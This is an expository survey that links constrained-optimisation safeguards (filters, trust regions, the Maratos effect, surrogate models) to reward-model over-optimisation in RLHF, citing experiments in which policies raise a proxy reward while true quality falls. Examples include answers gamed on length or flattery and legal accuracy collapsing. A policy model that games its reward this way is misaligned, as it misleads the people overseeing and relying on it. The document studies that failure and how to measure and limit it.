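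A point with zero gradient is called stationary. With constraints, a stationary point is one where the objective's gradient and the constraints' gradients balance, so no small feasible move improves the objective to first order. Fletcher and colleagues prove that, under reasonable conditions and from any starting point, the iterates of their filter method come arbitrarily close to at least one such point, unless the method fails to restore feasibility. A run that fails in this way typically ends where the violation is smallest locally, like the point $x=2$ in the example with conflicting constraints. *A Second Derivative SQP Method* (Gould and Robinson, 2008) gives a similar result for a merit function with a fixed weight, but the point is stationary for the merit function. If the weight is too small, that point may not be a solution of the original problem.

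None of these theorems guarantees a global optimum. The function $f(x) = x^4 - 2x^2 + 0.5x$ has two local minima. From $x=2$, full Newton steps converge to the one at $x=0.93$, where $f$ is −0.52. Every step has a ratio above 1, so a trust-region method would accept them all. The other minimum, at $x=-1.06$, is lower, with $f$ at −1.51. The tests only compare a step with the point it started from, so they can't detect a better region elsewhere. The textbook chapter *Fundamentals of Algorithms for Nonlinear Constrained Optimization* puts finding global solutions outside its scope.

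### A false alarm: the Maratos effect

The safeguards can also reject a very good step. Exler demonstrates this with an example due to Powell: minimise

$$2(x_1^2+x_2^2-1) - x_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_1^2+x_2^2-1=0.$$

On the unit circle the first term vanishes, so the solution is the point with the largest $x_1$, which is $(1,0)$. The multiplier there is 1.5, which makes the Hessian of the Lagrangian the identity matrix. In this example, the method uses that exact Hessian from the start.

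Start on the circle at an angle of 0.5 radians, which is the point $(0.878, 0.479)$. The SQP step follows the tangent to $(1.107, 0.059)$:

| | Before | After the full step |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the solution | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Objective | −0.88 | −0.65 |
| Constraint violation | 0 | 0.23 |

The new distance is exactly half the square of the old one, the fast convergence that makes SQP attractive. But the step worsens both the objective and the violation, so a merit function of the form $P$ rejects it for any weight. A filter that contains the starting pair also rejects it.

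With a weight of 2, the predicted fall in $P$ is 0.115, but $P$ actually rises by 0.69, so the ratio is −6. Starting closer to the solution doesn't change the ratio, because both changes are proportional to the square of the step's length. The ratio is −6 from every point on the circle except the solution and the point opposite it, where this step has zero length. *Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization Methods and Software* (2022) states more generally that such steps can occur however close the iterate is to a solution, a problem known as the Maratos effect.

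A backtracking search with $\rho=0.1$ would accept an eighth of the step, reducing the distance only from 0.49 to 0.44. The method still makes progress, but slowly, in the region where it should converge fastest.

*An SQP method for equality constrained optimization on manifolds* (2020) traces the effect to the curvature in the model. The subproblem uses the curvature of the Lagrangian, which is 1 here, while the objective's curvature is 4. The Lagrangian's curvature gives a good step, but that step follows the tangent off the circle, where the objective rises quickly, and the test measures the objective and the constraint violation.

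At some points even shrinking the step fails. *Trust-Region Sequential Quadratic Programming for Stochastic Optimization with Random Models* (2024) describes this happening at saddle points, and Powell's problem has a similar case at $(-1,0)$, the worst point on the feasible circle. With the multiplier for that point, the Lagrangian has curvature −1 along the tangent, so the predicted fall in the objective for a tangent step of length $t$ is $t^2/2$. The objective actually rises by $2t^2$ and the violation by $t^2$ for every $t$, so no radius is small enough and the method stays stuck at that point.

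### Second-order corrections and non-monotone acceptance

A second-order correction bends the step back towards the constraint. After computing $d$, the code measures the violation at $x+d$ and adds the smallest extra move that would cancel it, according to the constraint gradients at $x$. *A Sequential Cubic Programming Method with Second-Order Complexity Guarantees* (2026) gives the formula, in which $A$ holds those gradients as rows and $c$ is the constraint function:

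$$w = -A^T(AA^T)^{-1}c(x+d).$$

In Powell's example, the correction is $(-0.101, -0.055)$ and moves the trial point to $(1.007, 0.004)$. The violation there is 0.013 and the objective is −0.98, well below its starting value. With a weight of 2, the ratio is now 0.66, so the code accepts the step. The correction reduces the distance to the solution from 0.12 to 0.007. At $(-1,0)$ the same formula moves the point back inwards by $t^2/2$, and for small steps the objective then falls by almost exactly the predicted amount.

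The correction needs another evaluation of the true functions, so codes usually try it only on steps that look doubtful. *A Sequential Cubic Programming Method* uses it when the actual reduction falls short of the predicted one, and an algorithm in Exler's thesis tries it whenever the ratio is at most 0.75. Filter methods also use it, and Wächter and Biegler (2003) show in *Line Search Filter Methods for Nonlinear Programming* that it removes the Maratos effect from their method. The code in *On the Practical Implementation of a Sequential Quadratic Programming Algorithm* (2026) shortens the step only if the correction fails to produce an acceptable point.

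Because function evaluations can take a lot of computation, Exler prefers to change the merit function. The augmented Lagrangian subtracts each multiplier times its constraint value from the objective, then adds a squared penalty. In Powell's example, the subtraction is $1.5 \times 0.23$, or 0.34. This turns the objective's rise of 0.23 into a fall of 0.115, exactly as the model predicted. A moderate squared penalty preserves most of that fall. However, according to *Modified Line Search Sequential Quadratic Methods for Equality-Constrained Optimization* (2024), such merit functions are sensitive to how the code updates the penalty weight.

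Non-monotone methods keep the ordinary merit function but allow it to rise for a while. In one version, the watchdog technique, the code saves its best point, takes a few full steps without the usual test, and returns to the saved point if the merit function hasn't improved enough, so a temporary rise is harmless. From the starting point in Powell's example, again with a weight of 2, the first full step raises $P$ from −0.88 to −0.19. The second lowers it to −0.95 and brings the method within 0.007 of the solution. Gould and Robinson prove that a non-monotone version of their algorithm keeps its fast convergence near a solution.

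## How does true quality change as a policy is pushed against a reward model?

An SQP code evaluates the true function at every trial point. Measuring a policy's true reward at every checkpoint would similarly take many human judgements, so most of the careful measurements of over-optimisation come from simulations that use a larger reward model's scores in place of those judgements.

### The original experiment

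Gao, Schulman and Hilton set the pattern for these simulations in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their gold reward model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They used it to generate 100,000 synthetic comparisons, always marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They kept a tenth of the comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

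They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, separately using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that keeps each update small. The PPO runs had no KL penalty. They set the initial policy's average reward to zero and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, so a gold reward of 1 is one standard deviation above the initial policy's average.

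Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the model's weights, and its KL divergence from the reference policy has a simple formula:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This gives 5.9 nats for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10.0 for $n = 60{,}000$. Each further tenfold increase in $n$ adds about 2.3 nats.

With both methods, the gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, a 12-million-parameter proxy selected "A sponge", the correct answer. With 100, it selected a description of a tornado, which had a higher proxy score (0.90 against 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). With 30,000, it selected an answer about potholes, whose gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's, so the gold model evidently makes mistakes too. Results for single prompts are erratic, and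 the curves become smooth only when averaged over many prompts.

### The two laws and their peaks

Gao and colleagues write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence. The gold reward for best-of-n sampling fits

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

and for reinforcement learning it fits

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive and are estimated separately for each method. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the coefficient on the KL divergence in the RLHF objective, which is also written $\beta$.

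The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, and for reinforcement learning it is $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$. Solving for $d$ and substituting back gives:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gold reward at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
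| Distance at which the gain has gone | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

(A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum gold score for best-of-n, but that is the peak's position, not its height.)

In an invented best-of-n example with $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold reward peaks at 0.8 when $d = 2$ (4 nats), which takes about 147 samples. The whole gain disappears at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples.

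The peak is much more sensitive to $\beta$ for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n. With $\alpha = 1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the reinforcement learning peak from 7.4 nats to 20. Under the best-of-n law, the same 20% reduction in $\beta$ raises the KL divergence at the peak by only 56%.

The best-of-n law is quadratic in $d$, like SQP's local model. Its slope at $d=0$ is $\alpha$, its curvature is $-2\beta$, and a Newton step from $d=0$ lands exactly on the peak. SQP estimates the curvature from derivatives before taking the step, but Gao and colleagues fitted $\beta$ to gold scores measured over a wide range of distances, and an ordinary trainer doesn't have those scores.

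The proxy reward's curve is a poor guide to where true quality peaks. Gao and colleagues fitted the same formulas to the proxy scores and got much lower values of $\beta$, which would put the peak much too far away. Gold scores collected early in optimisation would help a little, but at a quarter of the peak distance the $\beta$ term has removed only an eighth of the linear gain $\alpha d$, compared with half at the peak. Small errors in the early measurements could hide most of the curvature.

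Another problem with the reinforcement learning law is that its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, and Gao and colleagues say it probably doesn't hold there. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$ makes the slope finite, but the modified law extrapolated substantially worse. The original law is least reliable near the starting point, where SQP's quadratic is most accurate.

The evidence is better at larger distances. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$. It predicted the new gold scores well, although the test extended the distance by only 4 nats.

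### What determines the coefficients

$\beta$ fell roughly logarithmically as reward-model size increased, so true quality peaked later and at a higher value with larger reward models. In reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ worked for every reward-model size. For best-of-n, $\alpha$ also changed smoothly with size.

Training the reward model on more comparisons also gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, but the coefficients did not follow as clean a trend. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted preferences hardly better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons barely helped, while training once on 8,000 different ones clearly did.

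Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher score, but both reached their highest score at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute the two coefficients to different kinds of reward error. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variances. Selecting for a high proxy reward then also selects for high noise, so on average the true reward rises by only half as much as the proxy. This kind of error makes the true reward rise more slowly, which lowers $\alpha$, but can't make it fall. The true reward falls only if its relationship to the proxy changes as the policy moves. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the reward model's training data, but not at the lengths an optimised policy reaches.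 Gao and colleagues think such failures account for most of $\beta$.

### Why a KL limit doesn't transfer between methods

PPO moved much further in KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same proxy reward, and its gold reward rose and later fell at larger divergences. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare how hard two methods have optimised. A policy can move many nats by changing its wording in ways that affect neither reward, while a well-targeted change can substantially alter its behaviour with little KL divergence. The two methods looked more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward, although PPO eventually reached a higher gold peak.

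Even the formula for best-of-n is only an upper bound on the KL divergence from the reference policy. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give a counterexample in which the reference policy has two equally likely responses. As $n$ increases, the formula grows without limit, but the policy can at most give the better response every time, which is $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, from the reference. The formula is accurate when every response is so improbable that $n$ samples rarely include duplicates. That is plausible for long answers, but much less plausible for short ones such as "A sponge".

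### The KL penalty as early stopping

When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty to their reinforcement learning runs, the gold reward at any given KL divergence stayed the same. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping training early would. The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

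Lambert, by contrast, writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance, though training may take more steps to get there. Later experiments mostly support Gao and colleagues on the narrower point that a penalty is an imprecise tool. In tests on a 1-billion-parameter policy, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that raising the penalty kept the policy closer to the reference but reduced exploration. A method that suppressed updates where the reward model was unreliable reached a higher peak gold score at a moderate KL divergence. The paper attributes the difference to the penalty controlling how far the policy moves but not in which direction.

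*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports a similar result with a method that handles responses outside the reward model's training distribution separately. Gold reward kept rising at distances where runs with an ordinary KL penalty had over-optimised. The peak in gold reward therefore depends on the training method as well as the reward model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that some recent developers have dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, because it slows training and may not improve the result.

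### Methods without a separate reward model

True quality also rises and then falls under direct preference methods such as DPO. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained summarisation models of three sizes with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They used seven settings of the KL penalty and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with reference summaries. The win rate usually fell once a model had moved past a certain KL distance from its starting point. Many runs did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data. The largest model showed little or no over-optimisation when trained with IPO.

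The reinforcement learning law from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the best-of-n form, fitted about as well. The evidence that quality rises and then falls is therefore stronger than the evidence for either formula. *RePO* (2025) fits the reinforcement learning law to a method with no reference policy, replacing $d$ with the average margin between preferred and rejected responses.

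### Must the curve have one peak?

Optimising against a flawed proxy doesn't always lower true quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which the proxy's score is too high by the same amount for every response, so selecting more strongly on that score does no harm.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) state a theorem that, in best-of-$n$ sampling, the average true reward either moves in one direction as $n$ grows or changes direction exactly once. The theorem therefore allows the reward to rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

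The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, but it doesn't hold for all of them. Suppose responses have a true reward of 1 if their proxy scores lie between the 50th and 95th percentiles or in the top 0.05%, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward is 0.45 for one sample, 0.75 for five, 0.05 for 100 and 0.99 for 10,000, so the curve turns twice. The conclusion holds if the average true reward at each proxy percentile turns at most once. This is a reasonable assumption for many reward models, but checking it requires true rewards.

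In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy misleading only for the highest-scoring 5% of responses. Even so, the highest-scoring of 50 samples comes from this group 92% of the time.

### How far more data moves the peak

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, address the relationship with data that Gao and colleagues couldn't describe cleanly. Their theory treats the true rewards of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, no policy can gain more than

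$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term limits the gain to $1.41\,\sigma d$, however good the reward model is. The second is a limit on what the comparisons can teach. They recommend increasing $K$ in line with $\log(pM)$, so doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.7 more nats.

The experiments on data size used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The data size $M$ ranged from 600 to 300,000, and responses were selected from up to 8,192 per prompt. Without label noise, the peak gold reward was nearly linear in $\sqrt{\log M}$, with an $R^2$ of 0.97 to 0.99. For the smallest proxy, a line in $\log M$ fitted almost equally well.

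We can learn more from these results about how high true quality peaks than about how it falls afterwards. In the construction that shows the bound is nearly achievable, the proxy reward equals the expected true reward given the comparisons, so optimising it harder eventually stops raising the true reward but never lowers it on average. The experiments also reweighted or selected existing responses rather than training a policy.

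### Newer kinds of reward

The same pattern appears when a model grades answers against a written list of criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a medical run in which the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

A legal-reasoning run in *Better Call Reward* (2026) seems to have gone wrong much sooner. Between steps 15 and 45, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% while the proxy reward rose, and the logged KL divergence was still below 0.01. The sample is small, but accuracy on a set of 320 questions fell by 43 percentage points over the whole run. Training code of this type often logs the average KL per token. If this code did, the total KL over a 300-token answer would have been about 2 nats at step 45. Any distance limit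 therefore has to be defined either per token or per answer.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied language models that judge by writing out a verdict. They trained story-writing policies with an online version of DPO, in which the judge keeps comparing new pairs of stories drawn from the current policy. A gold judge with 32 billion parameters then rated the policies on the Elo scale, which turns pairwise wins into ratings.

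A 4-billion-parameter policy trained against a judge of the same size that reasoned before answering reached a peak gold rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. A policy trained against an untrained judge was rated 542 at that step. Judges that reasoned first were more accurate on a fixed test set, but training against judges that answered immediately produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. Accuracy on a fixed set of responses therefore didn't show how well a judge would work when a policy was optimised against it.

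Some of their findings differ from those of Gao and colleagues. With the reasoning judge, the largest policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, so policy size seemed to affect when the peak came, at least when counted in steps. In a separate test with an immediate-answer judge, the weakest KL regularisation they tried gave the highest gold rating. This is consistent with the penalty acting like early stopping, since a strong penalty can keep a policy from reaching its peak.

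The gold ratings are also an imperfect measure of quality. In one of the higher-rated runs, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. Raychev and colleagues also had a different, larger model compare stories from the two kinds of training. It chose the stories from training with immediate-answer judges in only 42 of 80 cases, too close to half to confirm the gold judge's ranking.

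## What does a trust region assume that a reward model does not provide?

A reward model isn't a local quadratic like the one SQP uses, but that alone doesn't rule out a trust region. In 1998, Alexandrov and colleagues showed that the method works with almost any approximation, including a crude physical simulation, if it matches the true function's value and gradient at the current point. A reward model can easily match the value, but nothing in its usual training ensures that it matches the gradient.

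### The two matching conditions

Engineers had long optimised fast approximations of slow simulations. They kept each change to a design within a "move limit" set by intuition, and most of the theory covered only whether the procedure would solve the approximate problem. Alexandrov points out in *On Managing the Use of Surrogates in General Nonlinear Optimization and MDO* that this isn't enough, because a design that improves under a simplified model of airflow may be no better under a more accurate one.

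The two conditions apply to the approximation $a_k$ that the method uses at iteration $k$:

$$a_k(x_k) = f(x_k), \qquad \nabla a_k(x_k) = \nabla f(x_k).$$

Together they explain why shrinking the radius must eventually work. Suppose that the gradients of $f$ and $a_k$ have Lipschitz constants $L_f$ and $L_a$. The two functions start with the same value and slope, so only curvature can separate them, and after a step of length $\Delta$ they differ by at most $\tfrac12(L_f+L_a)\Delta^2$. The predicted fall shrinks more slowly. Alexandrov and colleagues require each step to achieve at least a fixed fraction $c$ of the fall that a linear model would promise, which for a short step is $c\,\Delta\,\|\nabla f(x_k)\|$. Dividing the error by the predicted fall gives a limit on how far the actual-to-predicted ratio $r$ can be from 1:

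$$|r-1| \le \frac{(L_f+L_a)\,\Delta}{2c\,\|\nabla f(x_k)\|}.$$

Halving the radius halves this limit, so the ratio must eventually exceed any threshold below 1 unless the gradient is zero. The constants affect only how many halvings this takes, but the convergence proof requires the curvature of the approximations to stay within a single bound for the whole run.

The approximation can be poor everywhere else, and a correction factor can make even a bad one match at the current point. Suppose that $f$ has value 4 and slope 2 there, while the approximation has value 5 and slope −1. The ratio of the true value to the approximate one is 0.8, and it increases at a rate of 0.56 as $x$ increases. Multiplying the approximation by $0.8 + 0.56s$, where $s$ is the step, gives it a value of 4 and a slope of $0.56\times5 - 0.8 = 2$ at the current point. The corrected approximation satisfies both conditions,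 even though the original sloped the wrong way. Computing the correction requires the true value and slope at the current point.

Line searches don't carry over as easily. Alexandrov and colleagues consider an optimiser that takes several steps on the approximation, from A to B and then to C. The step from A to B starts downhill on the true function, but the straight line from A to C may go uphill from the start, so shortening the move from A to C might never help. The optimiser would have to store the intermediate points and search back along the path it took. In a training run, the saved checkpoints are such points, and returning to an earlier one goes back along the path. Averaging the final weights with the initial ones moves along the straight line instead.

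Alexandrov extends the conditions to constrained problems, with a merit function and the usual ratio test. Each step first reduces the constraint violation, using a model that matches the constraints at the current point. It then improves the objective, using a model that matches the objective at the point just reached. *Analysis of Inexact Trust Region SQP Algorithms* allows errors in SQP's derivatives, but the accuracy it requires depends on how close the iterates are to being feasible and optimal.

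### When the gradients disagree

Suppose a policy can change only the length of its answers, and adding $s$ hundred words changes the true reward by $s - s^2$. Adding 50 words is best. Proxy A predicts a reward change of $s + s^2$. It has the right slope at the current length but curves the wrong way, so it favours ever longer answers. Proxy B predicts $-0.5s$, so it favours shorter answers. The table gives the actual-to-predicted ratio when the policy moves in the direction each proxy favours.

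| Change in length | Ratio with proxy A | Ratio with proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 0 | −4 |
| 50 words | 0.33 | −3 |
| 10 words | 0.82 | −2.2 |
| 1 word | 0.98 | −2.02 |

Shrinking the step fixes the problem with proxy A, even though its curvature has the wrong sign. With proxy B, the ratio approaches −2 and each step makes the answers worse, so a trust-region method would reject every step and keep reducing the radius forever.

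The gradients don't have to agree exactly. Carter (1989), in *Numerical optimization in Hilbert space using inexact function and gradient evaluations*, gives a convergence theory for trust-region methods in which neither the values nor the gradients are exact. The condition on the gradient holds automatically if its error is orthogonal to the approximate gradient. A short step along an approximate gradient $\hat g$ shows why. If the true gradient is $\hat g + \varepsilon$, then the ratio approaches

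$$1 + \frac{\varepsilon^T \hat g}{\|\hat g\|^2}$$

as the step shrinks. An orthogonal error contributes nothing, and an error 30% as long as $\hat g$ can't reduce the limit below 0.7.

This tolerance depends on the error's size relative to $\hat g$, which shrinks as a policy approaches the proxy's optimum. If the true reward is $-x^2$ and the proxy reward is $-(x-1)^2$, their slopes always differ by 2. At $x=-3$ the true slope is 6 and the proxy's is 8, so short steps have a ratio of about 0.75. The ratio drops to 0.5 at $x=-1$, to zero at $x=0$ and to −1 at $x=0.5$. Beyond $x=0$, this same error makes every step towards the proxy's optimum at $x=1$ lower the true reward.

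### Models built from samples

Derivative-free trust-region methods are a closer parallel to RLHF, because they deal with functions whose gradients nobody can compute. They build the model from the function's values at a set of sample points. Gratton and Vicente (2012), in *A Surrogate Management Framework Using Rigorous Trust-Region Steps*, use the standard accuracy requirement for such a model. It is fully linear on a region of radius $\Delta$ around $x$ if every step $s$ within the region satisfies

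$$\|\nabla f(x+s)-\nabla m(x+s)\| \le \kappa_g\Delta, \qquad |f(x+s)-m(x+s)| \le \kappa_f\Delta^2,$$

where the constants $\kappa_g$ and $\kappa_f$ are the same for every point and radius. The gradients can now differ at the current point, but the difference must vanish as the region shrinks.

Shrinking the radius won't achieve this if the samples stay where they are. The function $f(x)=\sqrt{1+x^2}$ has a slope of 0.894 at $x=2$, but a straight line through its values at 2 and −8 has a slope of −0.583. Moving down that line from $x=2$ therefore increases $f$, however short the step. Replacing the sample at −8 with one at 1 gives the line a slope of 0.822, and a sample at 1.9 gives 0.890.

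When the ratio is low, the algorithm therefore improves the model, typically with new samples, and keeps the radius unchanged if it can't certify that the model is fully linear on the current region. If the model is fully linear, it shrinks the radius. When the model's gradient becomes very small, the algorithm also rebuilds the model on smaller regions until the radius is comparable to that gradient, because the model may have levelled off where the true function hasn't. Similarly, a proxy reward that has stopped rising may have levelled off where the true reward hasn't.

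Gratton and Vicente also let any surrogate or heuristic propose a move first. If the true function falls by a required amount, the algorithm accepts the move; otherwise it takes an ordinary trust-region step. They prove that the true gradient approaches zero along some sequence of iterates, without assuming anything about the surrogate's accuracy. An ordinary reward model could therefore propose moves, but the guarantee would come from evaluating the true function and falling back on the trust-region step.

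In some problems even the sample values take a lot of computation. *Derivative-Free Bound-Constrained Optimization for Solving Structured Problems with Surrogate Models* (Curtis, Dezfulian and Wächter, 2024) allows approximations that take less computation, as long as their error is at most a constant times $\Delta^2$. The algorithm doesn't require the constant's value, but halving the radius $\Delta$ reduces the permitted error to a quarter. If a reward model's error were inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, as sampling error usually is, each halving would require 16 times as much data. The algorithm also still requires exact values at the current point and at every trial point.

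### How a reward model compares

The nearest equivalent to a true value at a trial point is an average of human judgements of the new policy's responses, which is slow to collect and noisy. Noise can distort the ratio test even when the model is good, because a short step changes the true reward only slightly and the noise may be larger than the change. *A Trust Region Method for the Optimization of Noisy Functions* (2022) shows that the classical method can then shrink its region too early and stop making progress, and it relaxes the test to allow for the noise. If the errors in the values and gradients are at most $\epsilon_f$ and $\epsilon_g$, the relaxed method keeps returning to points where the gradient is no larger than the order of $\sqrt{\epsilon_f}$ or $\epsilon_g$, whichever is greater. Collecting more judgements of each checkpoint would reduce $\epsilon_f$, but it wouldn't reduce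 $\epsilon_g$ if the gradient still came from the same reward model.

Of the two matching conditions, the one on values is trivial for a reward model, because its zero point is arbitrary.

The condition on gradients is much harder to meet. Let $e(x,y)$ be the reward error, and let $\phi$ stand for the policy's parameters. Averaged over prompts, the true gradient minus the proxy gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[e(x,y)\,\nabla_\phi \log\pi(y \mid x)\right].$$

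The gradients agree when the reward error is uncorrelated with every change that the parameters can make to the policy. Random errors unrelated to any adjustable feature of a response tend to cancel, but errors related to length, formatting or flattery don't, because the policy can produce more of each. If a policy could set the probability of every response separately, the gradients would agree only if the reward error were the same for all possible responses to a prompt. A network has less freedom, so more errors can cancel, but ordinary reward-model training doesn't aim to make them cancel.

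One way to bring the gradients closer is to choose carefully which responses people compare. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski et al., 2025) shows that the common practice of drawing both responses from the current policy leaves the gradient of the preference-training loss misaligned with that of the true objective, which is true reward minus the KL penalty. The paper works mainly with DPO, where the policy serves as its own reward model, so a step that reduces the loss also updates the policy. PILAF draws some pairs in the usual way. In the other pairs, one response comes from a version of the policy tilted further towards what it has learned to favour, and the other from a version tilted away. With the right mixture and weights, reducing the loss moves the policy in a direction that improves the true objective, apart from a second-order error.

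That error arises because the loss compares preference probabilities, while the objective depends on rewards. Errors in the probabilities are roughly proportional to errors in the rewards only when the learned rewards are nearly right. If the model scores two responses equally and their true rewards differ by 1, the linear approximation overstates the error in probability by 8%; if they differ by 4, it gives about twice the right value.

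In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model, where a reward model supplied the preference labels, a simplified version of the scheme cut labelling and computing costs by over 40% in one of two settings. So trainers can improve gradient agreement, but only by collecting fresh comparisons as the policy changes. The theorem also describes the average over unlimited data, so a finite batch adds sampling error.

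A reward model that stays fixed during a run is like the line through 2 and −8. Its comparisons are between outputs from an earlier policy, and smaller updates don't bring those outputs closer to the current policy.

Bounded curvature is the second-easiest requirement to meet, after the one on values. If the reward model's scores have a limited range and the policy's probabilities vary smoothly with its parameters, there is a limit to how sharply the average proxy reward can curve.

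### Is curvature what's missing?

Anyone with the reward model and the policy can estimate how the average proxy reward curves as the policy's parameters change, for instance by comparing its gradients at two nearby settings. So it would be inaccurate to say that reward models have no known curvature.

The average true reward also has limited curvature under the same conditions. For example, suppose an answer's true reward is 1 if its last digit is right and 0 otherwise. This reward changes abruptly between answers, but the average true reward is $p$, the probability that the policy gives the right digit.

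The trainer lacks a useful bound on how fast the reward error grows. Suppose an update moves a small probability $t$ from response A to response B. The proxy scores B 0.5 higher than A, but B's true reward is 0.2 lower. The average proxy reward then rises by $0.5t$ while the average true reward falls by $0.2t$, so the ratio of actual to predicted gain is −0.4 for every $t$. The error and the predicted gain are both proportional to $t$. In a trust-region method with matching gradients, the error would be proportional to $t^2$ and would become negligible relative to the predicted gain on short steps.

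This also helps explain why training can improve responses at first and then stop improving them. Early updates may favour responses whose higher scores reflect real improvements. Once most responses score highly, the remaining differences in score may be mostly reward error. The proxy reward looks much the same in both stages.

The error constant is unknown in SQP too, but the algorithm can find a workable step by trial. It checks the true value after each attempt, and the matching conditions guarantee that a short enough step will pass. With a reward model, each check requires human judgement, and if the model's gradient doesn't match the true gradient, every step may fail, however short.

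Computing the proxy's curvature more accurately wouldn't be enough to estimate the proxy's error, because many different true rewards are compatible with the same proxy. Any inference about the error requires an assumption about the true reward.

### Inferring error from sharpness

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann and colleagues assume that the true reward is Lipschitz with constant $L$, so two responses a distance $\delta$ apart can differ in true reward by at most $L\delta$. If the proxy's scores for such a pair differ by more than $L\delta$, at least one of the scores must be wrong.

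Let $P$ be the probability that two responses drawn from the policy form such a pair. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the reward model's excess preference loss, meaning how much worse it predicts preferences than the true reward would, is at least

$$2\left(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\right)^2 P,$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. The proof compares two probabilities for each sharp pair. The true probability that people prefer the first response must be between $1-\sigma(L\delta)$ and $\sigma(L\delta)$, but the reward model's prediction is outside the wider range from $1-\sigma(K)$ to $\sigma(K)$. A standard inequality turns the gap into a minimum loss. With $K=2$, $L\delta=0.5$ and $P=10\%$, the minimum is only 0.013 nats. Guessing every preference at random gives a total loss of 0.69, so a reward model could have a sizeable share of sharp pairs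 without the bound showing that it was very inaccurate.

Another result connects sharp pairs to the policy's parameters. It treats responses as points in a continuous space, with the policy adding normally distributed noise $Z$ to an average response. The proxy's slope can change at a rate of at most $M$. If small changes to the parameters, which move the average response by up to $D$, reduce the average proxy reward by at most $h$, then the proxy's slope at the average response is at most

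$$G = \frac{h}{D} + \frac{MD}{2} + M\,\mathbb{E}\|Z\|.$$

No sharp pair can occur within a distance $(K/\delta - G)/M$ of the average response, so $P$ is at most twice the chance that the noise exceeds that distance. In a one-dimensional example with $M=1$, $D=0.5$, $K/\delta=1.5$ and noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, fewer than one pair in 50,000 can be sharp when $h=0.1$. When $h=0.5$, the bound on $P$ is above 1, so it gives no guarantee.

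A flat maximum therefore limits how many sharp pairs there can be. But sharp pairs only give a lower bound on the loss, so having fewer of them doesn't limit how large the loss can be, because the reward model can still be wrong in ways that involve no sharp pairs.

Ackermann and colleagues steer training towards flat regions by maximising the average proxy reward minus a multiple of its squared gradient norm. Their code computes the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it, and computes it again on the same responses. The difference between the two gradients measures the proxy's curvature along that direction. If the slope is getting steeper, the penalty makes the update smaller. In one set of mathematics experiments, the method increased the time per policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

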